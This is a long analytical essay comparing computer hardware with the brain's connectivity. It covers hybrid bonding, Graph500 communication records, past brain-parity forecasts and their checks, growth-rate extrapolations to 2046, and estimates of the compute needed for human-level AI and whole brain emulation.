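JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, delayed the switch from solder to hybrid bonding by raising the maximum height of a memory stack from 720 to 775 micrometres. Tom's Hardware dates the decision to January 2026. Solder bumps take up height, and a stack of 16 dies would have had trouble fitting them in under the old limit. The new limit allows about 3.4 micrometres more per die, which was enough. SK hynix plans to use solder in its 16-die stacks and keep hybrid bonding as a backup. The pads in this generation are 10 micrometres apart, and at that spacing hybrid bonding would add cost without enough benefit. Memory makers should now first use hybrid bonding between about 2027 and the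 end of the decade.

Memory makers met customers' demand for more bandwidth with the cheaper, less dense kind of link, which supports the sceptics on physical density. They will presumably do so again whenever a looser standard or a faster signal costs less than finer pads.

But the industry has only postponed hybrid bonding. Besi's sales of bonding equipment were about €36 million in 2023, so the 2026 forecast is a 13-fold increase. SK hynix is still testing hybrid-bonded stacks of 12 dies. Samsung says the method lets heat escape more easily, which will matter more as stacks get taller. Chipmakers already use hybrid bonding to make logic chips in volume, including processors that AMD sells largely to gamers.

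### What the Graph500 record shows about AI clusters

The Graph500 record, however, suggests that commercial money could help close the gap. The benchmark measures how fast a machine follows links in a large graph, which depends more on communication than on the regular arithmetic used in LINPACK. Governments paid for the earlier record-holders, Sequoia in the United States and Fugaku in Japan, but NVIDIA took the record in 2025 with 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those GPUs would cost $200 million to $250 million. Customers want such machines for AI, so their capacity for irregular communication was a by-product.

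Later progress counts against Dettmers's 2015 argument that poor networks "severely limited" supercomputers built with GPUs. AI training needed better networks, companies paid for them, and within ten years GPUs held the record on a communication benchmark.

The record is evidence about traffic, however, and provides little evidence about the other measures. NVIDIA's machine searched a much smaller graph than Fugaku did, and its GPUs still share a small number of links. The two cases are therefore compatible. In both, customers paid to move more data, and suppliers met that demand without brain-like wiring.

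### What evidence would change people's minds

Much depends on whether future AI will need sparse, irregular communication. Mixture-of-experts models, which prompted the new layout of Google's TPU 8i network, are a mild example, but their traffic moves in fairly large blocks between chips, whereas a brain sends tiny signals between billions of cells. The sceptics' case would weaken if a leading AI company trained a model with scattered connections that beat a transformer at the same cost, or if buyers started choosing chips because each one connects directly to many more neighbours. Optimists would have reason to reconsider if small models that fit on a few chips took over most of the market, as Dettmers thinks they could.

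Demand from robot makers could matter as much as demand from data centres. If robots need hardware that learns from a single stream of experience, manufacturers would have a reason to buy millions of neuromorphic chips, and the third view would lose its main premise. If ordinary low-power AI chips are good enough for robots, as they have been for phones, public funding will probably remain the main support for brain-like designs.

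People also disagree about what happens when transistors stop improving. Dettmers treats this as the end of progress, but it could also lead companies to invest in denser links. Huawei, which can't buy the newest machines for printing transistors, has already reached a pad pitch of 1.5 micrometres. Tom's Hardware reports that other Chinese researchers want to stack older logic chips with memory for the same reason. Companies that can still buy better transistors have less need to do this. In mid-2026, Tom's Hardware was watching for a leading logic chip with a pad pitch below 9 micrometres to be made in large volumes. If NVIDIA or AMD followed Huawei to 1 or 2 micrometres, that would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than a laboratory record.

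The spending also has to last. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that better AI requires exponentially growing investment, which will probably run into bottlenecks around 2030. One is manufacturing capacity. Longport reports that ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest transistors, can build about 70 a year and will barely exceed 100 a year by 2030. Bonding equipment comes from other suppliers and works on older chips too, so a shortage of ASML's machines wouldn't limit links directly. A fall in AI spending would limit them, because the same few customers pay for both kinds of equipment.

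## What do past forecasts and current trends imply for the next twenty years?

Several forecasts of brain-level hardware are now old enough to check. Most of them measured arithmetic, so their success or failure mainly shows how the price of arithmetic has changed. Only one, from AI Impacts in 2015, estimated the price of communication.

### The main forecasts

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing speed from that of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions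 a second. Moravec expected $1,000 machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Scaling by volume was a fairly arbitrary choice. The retina has about 100 million neurons, and Moravec put the brain's total at 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would therefore multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and make the estimate a hundred times lower.

The forecast was about right for arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips companies bought at the end of 2025 did 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second per dollar. A 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That price covers only the chip, and multiplying two numbers is simpler than running general instructions, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in today's money.

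Moravec counted connections only as memory. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would need 100 million megabytes. This matched his speed estimate, because computers had long had about one megabyte per MIPS. The ratio is now far lower. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory, about 12,000 times less than Moravec's ratio implies for that speed. Storing 100 million megabytes in fast memory would take about 350 Rubin GPUs, which cost far more than $1,000.

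Ray Kurzweil's forecast in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* did use the number of connections. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020. The assumed rate is at least 100 times the average firing rate of real neurons, so the total is 30 to 1,100 times the 18 to 640 trillion signals that cross the brain's synapses each second. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips provided about 1/230 of Kurzweil's figure in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1/115 in 8-bit.

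The price limit makes a large difference. With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the forecast failed for hardware that costs $1,000 to buy but has come true for hardware that costs $100 an hour. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) used the hourly limit, which is about what a well-paid person earns, and forecast a date of about 2019 for Kurzweil's estimate. That much computation would now take about 20 H100s, which rent for around $50 an hour in total.

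Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron about 10²². The roadmap treated synapses as data to store and update. Grace calculated that the cost of the computing power it called for would fall to $100 an hour between about 2019 and 2049. The early date was too optimistic, because 10¹⁸ operations a second still cost about $2,500 an hour on rented H100s in 2025, even assuming 16-bit numbers and every chip running at peak speed.

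| Forecast | What it measured | Brain's level | Expected | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Instructions per second | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly met for arithmetic, not for fast memory |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations at connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | $1,000 by about 2020 | 115 to 230 times too expensive |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Operations and stored detail | 10¹⁸ per second or more | $100 an hour between about 2019 and 2049 | About $2,500 an hour at the low end |
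| AI Impacts, 2015 | Signals crossing connections | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS | $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028 | $900 to $32,000 an hour |

None of these forecasts included a date for matching the brain's fan-out or physical density. They also came from a small circle of people. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing predictions of human-level AI rather than hardware, found that three groups accounted for about 70% of the forecasts in one collection. One was a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s.

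### Testing the price of communication

AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* based its starting price for traversed edges per second (TEPS) on the supercomputer Sequoia. Sequoia cost $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over an assumed life of five years. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour added $394 an hour. Dividing the total by Sequoia's 23,751 billion TEPS gives an hourly price of $0.26 per billion TEPS.

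At that price, matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts assumed a tenfold improvement every four years, so the time needed to reach $100 an hour was

4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years to 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years

That put the date between about 2022 and 2028, although the researchers said they were very unsure of the growth rate.

NVIDIA's 2025 record run in Dallas reached 410,000 billion TEPS on 8,192 H100s. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would cost $20,480 an hour, or about $0.05 an hour per billion TEPS.

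The price therefore fell about fivefold in 11 years, an improvement of about 16% a year. At the assumed rate of 78% a year, it would have fallen about 560-fold. At $0.05, the brain's traffic would cost $900 to $32,000 an hour. If the price keeps improving by 16% a year, the hourly cost will fall to $100 in about 2040 for the low estimate of the brain's traffic and 2064 for the high one.

The choice of rental rate makes little difference here. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 prices of about $2.80 an hour for November 2025, with some contracts as low as $1.45. Those rates give $0.03 to $0.06 per billion TEPS.

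A more serious problem is that the Sequoia price covers only hardware and electricity, while rent also pays for buildings, staff and profit. An H100 that costs $25,000 to $30,000 and lasts five years comes to $0.61 to $0.72 an hour with cheap electricity. The record run would then cost about $0.013 per billion TEPS, a 20-fold improvement on Sequoia, or 31% a year. This somewhat understates the cost of the H100 system, because it leaves out the rest of the servers and the network, which Sequoia's price included. Even at this price, the brain's traffic would cost $230 to $8,300 an hour, so the forecast was much too optimistic.

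Better software accounts for part of the improvement. In June 2025, Graph500 listed the same Dallas cluster at 127 trillion TEPS on 512 nodes (4,096 GPUs). Five months later, with twice as many GPUs, it was 3.2 times as fast, so each GPU was following about 60% more links per second. NVIDIA had written new software that lets GPUs send each other messages without going through ordinary processors. Fugaku's score also doubled without new hardware, from about 103 trillion TEPS in 2020 (中尾, 2021, *Graph500*) to 204 trillion by 2025.

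### Small graphs are much cheaper

A single computer with 64 processor cores, on Graph500's list of energy-efficient machines, reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of them would match the low estimate for the brain's traffic, and about 350 would match the high one. If such a computer costs $50,000, which is a guess, a billion TEPS costs about $0.0006 an hour. That is about 420 times less than on Sequoia, which is close to the improvement AI Impacts expected.

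But the brain has at least 160,000 times as many synapses as that computer's graph had edges, and searching ten small graphs on ten computers is not equivalent to searching one large graph. Another single machine on the list searched a graph with 17 billion edges, but it was a little over half as fast and used twice as much power. It would take more than 10,000 such machines, plus a network to connect them, to hold a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses.

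In 2015 AI Impacts found that an iPad 3 and Sequoia both cost $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, so the size of the machine seemed to have little effect on the price. If the guess about the 64-core computer is even roughly right, a large price gap has since opened, and most of the progress has been in following links within one machine rather than between machines.

### Why the assumed rate was wrong

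The TEPS benchmark was too new to show a long trend, so AI Impacts inferred the tenfold improvement every four years from the growth in arithmetic per dollar. Its researchers compared eight supercomputers and found that they typically managed 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion arithmetic operations a second. Arithmetic per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years for 25 years, so the researchers assumed that TEPS per dollar would do the same.

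The link between TEPS and arithmetic has held up well. The H100s in the record run achieved 1.5 billion TEPS for every trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second. But 64-bit arithmetic per dollar has not grown as assumed, because chip makers concentrated on arithmetic with very short numbers, which does little to speed up a graph search.

TEPS per dollar has improved by 16% to 31% a year, depending on how one counts costs. This is close to the long-run growth of bandwidth per chip, which has been about 26% a year for memory and about 18% for links between chips. Bandwidth trends are a better guide for forecasting communication than trends in arithmetic performance.

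### How to extrapolate the four measures

If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(gap) / ln(annual growth)

The gap is the target divided by the starting value, and the annual growth is a factor, such as 1.15 for 15%.

**Physical density.** TSMC plans to reduce its hybrid bonding pitch from 6 micrometres in 2025 to 4.5 in 2029. This would increase the number of pads per square millimetre from about 28,000 to 49,000, a factor of 1.78, or about 15% a year. Mouse grey matter has 2 million axons per square millimetre, 72 times the 2025 figure. At that rate, hybrid bonding would close the gap in ln(72) / ln(1.155), or about 30 years, reaching the density of mouse grey matter in 2055.

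This date depends heavily on the years used to measure growth. TSMC reduced its pad spacing from 9 micrometres to 6 in the two years before 2025, which increased pad density by 50% a year. At that pace, it would reach 2 million pads per square millimetre by 2036. At the 26% annual rate for 2023 to 2029, it would get there in about 2043.

The date also depends on which part of the brain is the target. If pad density grows 15% a year, it would match the density of fibres in human white matter between 2034 and 2044, and the estimates for human grey matter between 2042 and 2058. If only half the pads carry signals, each date is about five years later. At the same growth rate, the vertical links in a 16-layer memory stack would not match the density of synapses in human cortex until the 2070s or 2080s.

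The record for communication traffic, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), rose from 23.8 trillion in late 2014 to 410 trillion in late 2025. That is a 17-fold increase, or 30% a year, and the rate was similar before and after 2020. Computers passed the low estimate for the brain by 2014. The record must grow by another factor of 1.6 to reach the high estimate, which would take less than two years at 30% a year.

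**Connection count.** The record-holder in 2025 searched a graph with about 2.2 trillion vertices, the same size as the one Sequoia had searched by 2014. The size of the largest graph on the list, which Fugaku searched, grew fourfold over the same period. That is only 14% a year, but it reflects what supercomputer operators chose to run. A pod of Google's TPU 8t chips could already store 200 trillion connections, and supercomputers' memory grew 540-fold between 2004 and 2024, or 37% a year.

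The trend in fan-out is the hardest to interpret. NVIDIA's GPUs went from 4 links in 2016 to 36 in 2026, or 25% growth a year. If that continued, a GPU would have as many links as an average neuron has synapses by about 2045 to 2047. But the 36 links go to switches, and other designs have barely changed. Google's chips have gone from four neighbours to six, and Cerebras' cores still have only a few. The average growth across the three companies is closer to 10% a year.

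### Three cases to 2046

The slow case for connection count starts from the same TPU pod but assumes 25 bytes per connection, as in recent brain simulations. The fast case starts from the combined memory of the roughly 400,000 Rubin GPUs that the largest AI data centre could power. For traffic, the fast case assumes that the same number of GPUs could each follow links as fast as each H100 did in the record run. This is optimistic because efficiency usually falls as machines grow.

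The slow case for density starts at a pitch of 9 micrometres, which Intel and Fujitsu still use, and the central case starts at TSMC's pitch of 6 micrometres. The fast case starts at the 1.5-micrometre pitch of Huawei's phone processor and uses the growth rate for 2023 to 2029.

| Measure (brain's level) | Case | Starting level | Growth a year | Level in 2046 | Matches the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
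| Connection count (180 to 320 trillion) | Slow | 80 trillion | 14% | 1,100 trillion | 2032 to 2037 |
| | Central | 200 trillion | 37% | 110,000 trillion | By 2028 |
| | Fast | 11,500 trillion | 37% | 6 million trillion | Already |
| Fan-out (2,100 to 3,700) | Slow | 6 | 0% | 6 | Never |
| | Central | 36 | 10% | 240 | 2069 to 2075 |
| | Fast | 36 | 25% | 2,900 | 2045 to 2047 |
| Physical density (2 million per mm²) | Slow | 12,000 | 15% | 220,000 | 2061 |
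| | Central | 28,000 | 15% | 570,000 | 2055 |
| | Fast | 440,000 | 26% | 45 million | 2033 |
| Traffic (18 to 640 trillion TEPS) | Slow | 410 trillion | 18% | 13,000 trillion | 2028 |
| | Central | 410 trillion | 30% | 83,000 trillion | 2027 |
| | Fast | 20,000 trillion | 30% | 3.5 million trillion | Already |

Connection count and traffic reach the brain's level well before 2046 even in the slow cases, because the gaps are already so small that growth rates hardly matter. Fan-out and physical density start far below the brain's level, so their dates depend heavily on the growth rate and range over decades in the table.

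We can have little confidence in the fast-case date for fan-out, because a rack of 72 GPUs would need about 209,000 links, or 2,900 per GPU, compared with about 2,600 per rack now. Designers could reach that number by splitting each GPU's bandwidth among many more links, but each link would be slower, and today's AI models would gain little.

The dates of 2040 to 2064, based on rental prices, are at the slow end of the cost projections. If the starting point is instead the cost of owning the GPUs, and TEPS per dollar improves 31% a year, the cost of handling the brain's traffic falls to $100 an hour between 2029 and 2042. If TEPS per dollar improved 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for arithmetic, the dates would be 2028 to 2037.

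### Limits on money, power and public records

Some of the growth rates can't last until 2046. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, on current trends, the leading AI machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. If the number of chips then kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 3.7 billion in 2046. At the same power per chip, that machine would use nearly five times as much electricity as the world generates today.

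Matching the brain's traffic and connection count would take far fewer chips than that. Even the central traffic figure for 2046 is only about 200 times the 2025 record. The GPUs in the record run could draw 5.7 megawatts, so 200 times as many would need about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the power of today's largest AI data centre.

Prices can also rise for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand for AI surged, and memory prices were rising too. Following the same number of links on the same rented machine cost more in April than in November. A few years of shortage could easily keep costs on the slow path, even as new chips improved.

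Public records may become a less useful guide. MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's science ministry, still lists the Dallas cluster first on Graph500 in June 2026, ahead of China's LineShine and Fugaku. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by arithmetic speed, found only 27 new systems on its November list, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. Their owners have little reason to spend time on a graph benchmark, so the best public score could level off while machines keep getting faster.

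### Laboratory results and physical limits

At 15% a year, TSMC's products would take about 47 years to match the pad density of imec and EV Group's test wafers. Even in the fast case, products wouldn't reach that density until about 2043, so manufacturers wouldn't need to go far beyond what researchers have already built.

A new manufacturing method could also cause a jump, which a constant growth rate can't represent. If monolithic 3D became practical for ordinary processors, the number of links between layers could rise more than a thousandfold within one or two generations. However, heat may limit stacks of busy processors to a few layers, which would leave plenty of links across each boundary but very few through the volume of the stack.

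Moravec gives a reason not to take warnings about limits too seriously. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers predicted that chips would soon get too hot and need more external connections than could fit. Manufacturers solved these problems with changes such as lower voltages, better heat sinks and denser pins. Moravec's explanation is that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way". There is clearly such an incentive to increase bandwidth, but nobody has yet shown that there is one to give each chip thousands of direct links.

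### AI-assisted chip design

Chip makers now use AI to design chips. TOP500's news feed reported in November that NVIDIA and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had introduced AI models meant to automate more of chip design. If AI halved the time between chip generations and each generation still brought the same improvement, the waiting times in the table would halve. In the central case, physical density would then match mouse grey matter in about 2040 instead of 2055, and fan-out would match an average neuron's between 2047 and 2050.

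That is probably too fast for density. A finer bonding pitch requires flatter surfaces, cleaner factories and more accurate machines, which companies still have to build and test. AI can suggest better processes, but running wafers through a plant still takes months, and building a plant still takes years.

Traffic could benefit sooner because much of the recent progress came from software, and AI systems can try many versions of a program without waiting for a new chip.

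The effect on fan-out could be larger still, though this is more speculative. Much of the cost of an unusual chip is the skilled labour needed to design it and write its software, and a small research group has to spread that cost over few customers. If AI did most of this work, groups that want brain-like wiring could afford to try many more designs, even without a mass market. They would still have to pay for manufacturing, which is very expensive on the newest processes.

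## Does progress in AI depend on matching the brain's connections?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI does not need a machine wired like a brain to equal human abilities, because today's best models do a great deal of skilled work on chips with a few dozen links each. If it did, the forecasts for fan-out and physical density would also be forecasts for AI. There is still a serious argument that a capable machine needs to communicate as much as a brain does. For copying a particular brain, the number of connections is a direct requirement.

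### The argument from communication

In 2015 AI Impacts argued that communication is probably a bottleneck for machines as capable as the brain. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The brain spends much of its volume and energy on sending signals from place to place.
2. Natural selection would probably have moved those resources elsewhere if extra communication weren't valuable, so communication probably limits what a brain can do.
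3. A machine with the same abilities will therefore probably need to communicate about as much.

Communication clearly takes a lot of the brain's energy, but estimates of how much depend on what counts as communication. AI Impacts puts it at 10% or more of the brain's energy, while Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives four fifths for the human cortex. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts and computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts. The boundary between communication and computation is partly arbitrary. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, points out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020) that even a multiplication is in some sense mostly communication over very short distances.

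The argument that communication is a bottleneck because it uses so much of the brain's resources is weaker. If natural selection balanced the brain's energy use well, a little more energy would help about equally whether it went to axons or to synapses, and neither would be the bottleneck. Christiano thinks an even split between communication and computation is reasonable for many kinds of machine, because giving either one half of the maximum resources usually brings at least half the benefit. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, observes that processors, like brains, are mostly wiring by volume. Devoting many resources to wiring may be normal for large computing devices. The brain also has to use slow fibres that living cells can grow and maintain, so some of its resource use may reflect its materials more than its tasks.

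AI Impacts concedes that a machine with a different design might have a different bottleneck. Designers can also trade computation for communication, or the reverse. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving each artificial neuron more internal computation so the network can send fewer signals. Christiano describes the opposite trade, in which a machine makes up for having less computing power than a brain by communicating more.

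Even if all three steps are right, they establish only a requirement for traffic, not for fan-out or physical density. Fast shared wires can meet that requirement. The record of 410 trillion traversed edges per second is already within the brain's range of 18 to 640 trillion.

### Carlsmith's estimate of computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the number.

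| Method | Reasoning | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals that cross synapses and allow roughly 1 to 100 operations for each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Find software that does the job of one part of the brain and scale it up | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | Work out the most that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare the brain's communication with a computer's and infer its computation | up to 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

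Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight and concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough. Carlsmith puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so by the 10¹⁵ estimate a single chip can already do enough arithmetic.

The functional method involves a lot of guesswork. One version starts with an image classifier that needs 10⁹ operations per picture and runs it ten times a second, about as fast as people can recognise images. Carlsmith supposes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much arithmetic and would do 1% of the visual cortex's work. Scaling up by neuron count gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith doubts that percentages like this 1% mean much.

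The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a result from physics which implies that erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts can therefore power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This limits how much arithmetic a machine would need, but only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit. Several of Carlsmith's experts thought that very likely, but the laws of physics don't require it.

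For the communication method, Carlsmith used Christiano's figures. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can come at any of 1,000 moments, so it carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Timing it to the microsecond would only double that. Christiano estimates that the brain moves about 1 gigabyte a second over long distances and 100 gigabytes a second over short ones. A V100 GPU from 2017 could move about 300 gigabytes a second to other chips and 1,000 to and from its own memory. If a chip that communicates better than a brain also computes at least as well, the brain needs no more than the 10¹⁴ operations a second that a V100 performs. A Rubin GPU exceeds Christiano's estimates for the brain by a factor of 3,600 over long distances and 220 over short ones.

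Including memory greatly changes the comparison. Carlsmith calculates that storing as much as the brain's synapses do would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together can do thousands of times as much arithmetic as one chip. The higher range in the table comes from supercomputers, which can perform 500 to 600 operations per second for each edge they traverse per second. Carlsmith puts little weight on either version, partly because the ratio of computation to communication in computers has changed so much.

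All these estimates assume the machine has as much memory and bandwidth as it can use. One H100 may compute fast enough to match a brain, but storing all the brain's synapses would take thousands of H100s.

A machine might not need that many connections, though. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because many unreliable neurons represent the same thing. He also applies the mechanistic method to a V100 chip. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times what the chip actually does. Counting synapses could similarly overstate how much computation a brain does.

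### How much computing one neuron does

Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10²¹ operations a second is a million times Carlsmith's central figure. It is the product of six numbers:

86 billion neurons × 200 time steps a second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × 250 dendrite branches × 5 ≈ 10²¹

One 5 accounts for effects in the synapses that last five time steps, and the other accounts for effects in the branches that last as long. Dettmers's post lists 10 trillion synapses for the whole brain, but 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each would have 860 trillion.

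Dettmers includes the branches because dendrites can produce their own spikes, which may trigger the neuron's main spike or, more rarely, suppress it. In Dettmers's view, this makes a single neuron similar to a whole convolutional network, a type of layered network used to recognise images. Dettmers calls the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out information processing by proteins and genes inside the cell.

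Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, objects to the multiplication. Most synapses are far from most branches, so a program could process the synapses first and then combine their effects branch by branch, instead of doing a separate calculation for every pair. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or roughly 240 times fewer. The program can also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of recalculating the last five steps in every combination, which saves up to another factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which saves about another factor of ten. Byrnes puts the total reduction at a factor of around 50,000, but offers this only as a case against Dettmers's number and asks readers not to turn it into a new estimate.

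Byrnes's objection to multiplying synapses by branches is convincing, but independent evidence shows that neurons are complicated. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Carlsmith scales up a network of this kind to the whole brain and also gets 10²¹ operations a second. However, the network's designers wanted it to predict a neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and Carlsmith thinks smaller networks may be good enough.

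Much of what a neuron does may also be unnecessary in a computer. Byrnes gives the example of oscillators. The brain makes them from circuits so intricate that neuroscientists have struggled to understand them, while a programmer can write a sine function in one line.

The dispute is mainly about arithmetic, since computation in the dendrites doesn't add axons. If Dettmers is right, an artificial network might need several layers of weights to replace each neuron, and so more weights than the brain has synapses. But most of the extra connections would be within the small groups of units that each replace one neuron, where connections are easiest to provide.

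### Weights and synapses

A model's weights are its closest counterpart to synapses, since training adjusts them much as experience adjusts synapses. AI companies often keep the sizes of their leading models secret, but the hardware puts a rough ceiling on them. At one byte per weight, a model that fits in one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has at most about a ninth as many weights as the brain has synapses. Two trillion weights would be at most about 1% of the brain's synapse count.

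Models within that ceiling can often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Quanta Magazine reports that neural networks beat world champions at chess and Go and predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy. These tasks cover only part of what a brain can do, but they show that a machine can do long and difficult intellectual work without as many connections as a brain.

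The two counts are only loosely comparable. A synapse is a physical junction that handles about one signal a second, whereas a weight is a number that a chip may read dozens of times a second. For example, a model that uses 500 billion weights per token and writes 50 tokens a second uses weights 25 trillion times a second. That rate is already within the range for signals crossing the brain's synapses, although the model uses less than 1% as many connections as the brain.

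Many copies of a model can also share one set of weights, which brains can't do with synapses. *Brain Efficiency* argues that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances of a brain-sized network this way, and that we mainly lack knowledge of the brain's algorithms. New chips could plausibly provide the memory needed. At one byte per weight, 1,000 H100s could store 80 trillion weights, less than half the low estimate for the brain's synapses, but 1,000 Rubin GPUs could store 288 trillion.

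However, a synapse may do more than a weight. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. That minimum is less than an 8-bit weight stores, but synapses also change over milliseconds, minutes and days. One neuroscientist told Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Ordinary artificial networks have no obvious equivalent of neuromodulators, chemicals that Quanta Magazine describes as spreading through whole brain regions and changing how neurons there behave for seconds or minutes.

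AI models also learn from far more text and images than a person could get through in a lifetime. The brain's many connections may help it learn from fewer examples, and AI may make up for having fewer connections by using more data. If so, a machine might need many more weights than today's models have to learn from as few examples as a person does. This is the most plausible way connection count could still hold AI back, but better training methods might solve the problem just as well.

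### Copying a particular brain

Whole brain emulation is a different goal. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation, in their terms, only has to produce the same outputs. Their example is a language model that has learned from a person's diary to write like that person. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

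An emulation at the level of neurons and synapses must reproduce which cells connect and how strongly. But the connections can be stored in memory, so even an emulation doesn't need chips with brain-like fan-out or physical density. A compact table of these connections would take 0.7 to 1.3 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental problem than limited memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth.

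Shapson-Coe and colleagues collected 1.4 petabytes of data from the cubic millimetre of human cortex they mapped, slightly more than the finished table for a whole brain would fill. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, around two million times as much as the table. Taking the images within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. The software's mistakes would also need correcting, which took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron in the surgical sample. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work.

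AI is making it cheaper to reconstruct neurons. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

A wiring diagram also doesn't show how the neurons behave. No method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In people, the best probes have recorded about 100 neurons at a time during surgery, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will never be possible. Researchers would therefore have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

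Hardware stopped being the main obstacle to emulating a fruit fly some time ago. Researchers have complete maps of adult fly brains, and a single GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size. Models based on the maps reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits, but Zanichelli and colleagues still treat a validated emulation of a fly as a future goal.

Large simulations with made-up wiring are weak evidence of progress towards either goal. After fitting, the Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons correlated at 0.75 with brain-scan signals across the cortex, even though its individual connections didn't come from a real brain. Dettmers argues that a brain simulation is weak evidence about AI unless it can do something useful, such as recognise images.

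### What a forecaster can infer

Hardware that matches the brain's connection count or traffic would remove one possible obstacle to human-level AI, but that doesn't mean such AI will arrive at the same time. Someone still has to find the right software and pay to train it, and training takes far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith cites an image network that took a billion times as much arithmetic to train as it uses to classify one picture.

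There is also no reason to expect a jump in ability at 200 trillion connections. More memory and bandwidth let companies run larger models and run them faster, whether the number of connections is above or below the brain's.

AI has advanced this far on hardware whose fan-out and physical density are far below the brain's, so a continuing gap is little reason to expect progress to stall. The gap would matter more if models stopped improving on current hardware and networks with many scattered connections did better.

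A shortage of memory is much stronger evidence against being able to emulate a whole brain than ample memory is evidence for it. An emulation that needs all of a brain's synapses can't run without enough memory to hold them, but it also needs measurements of a brain detailed enough to fill that memory.
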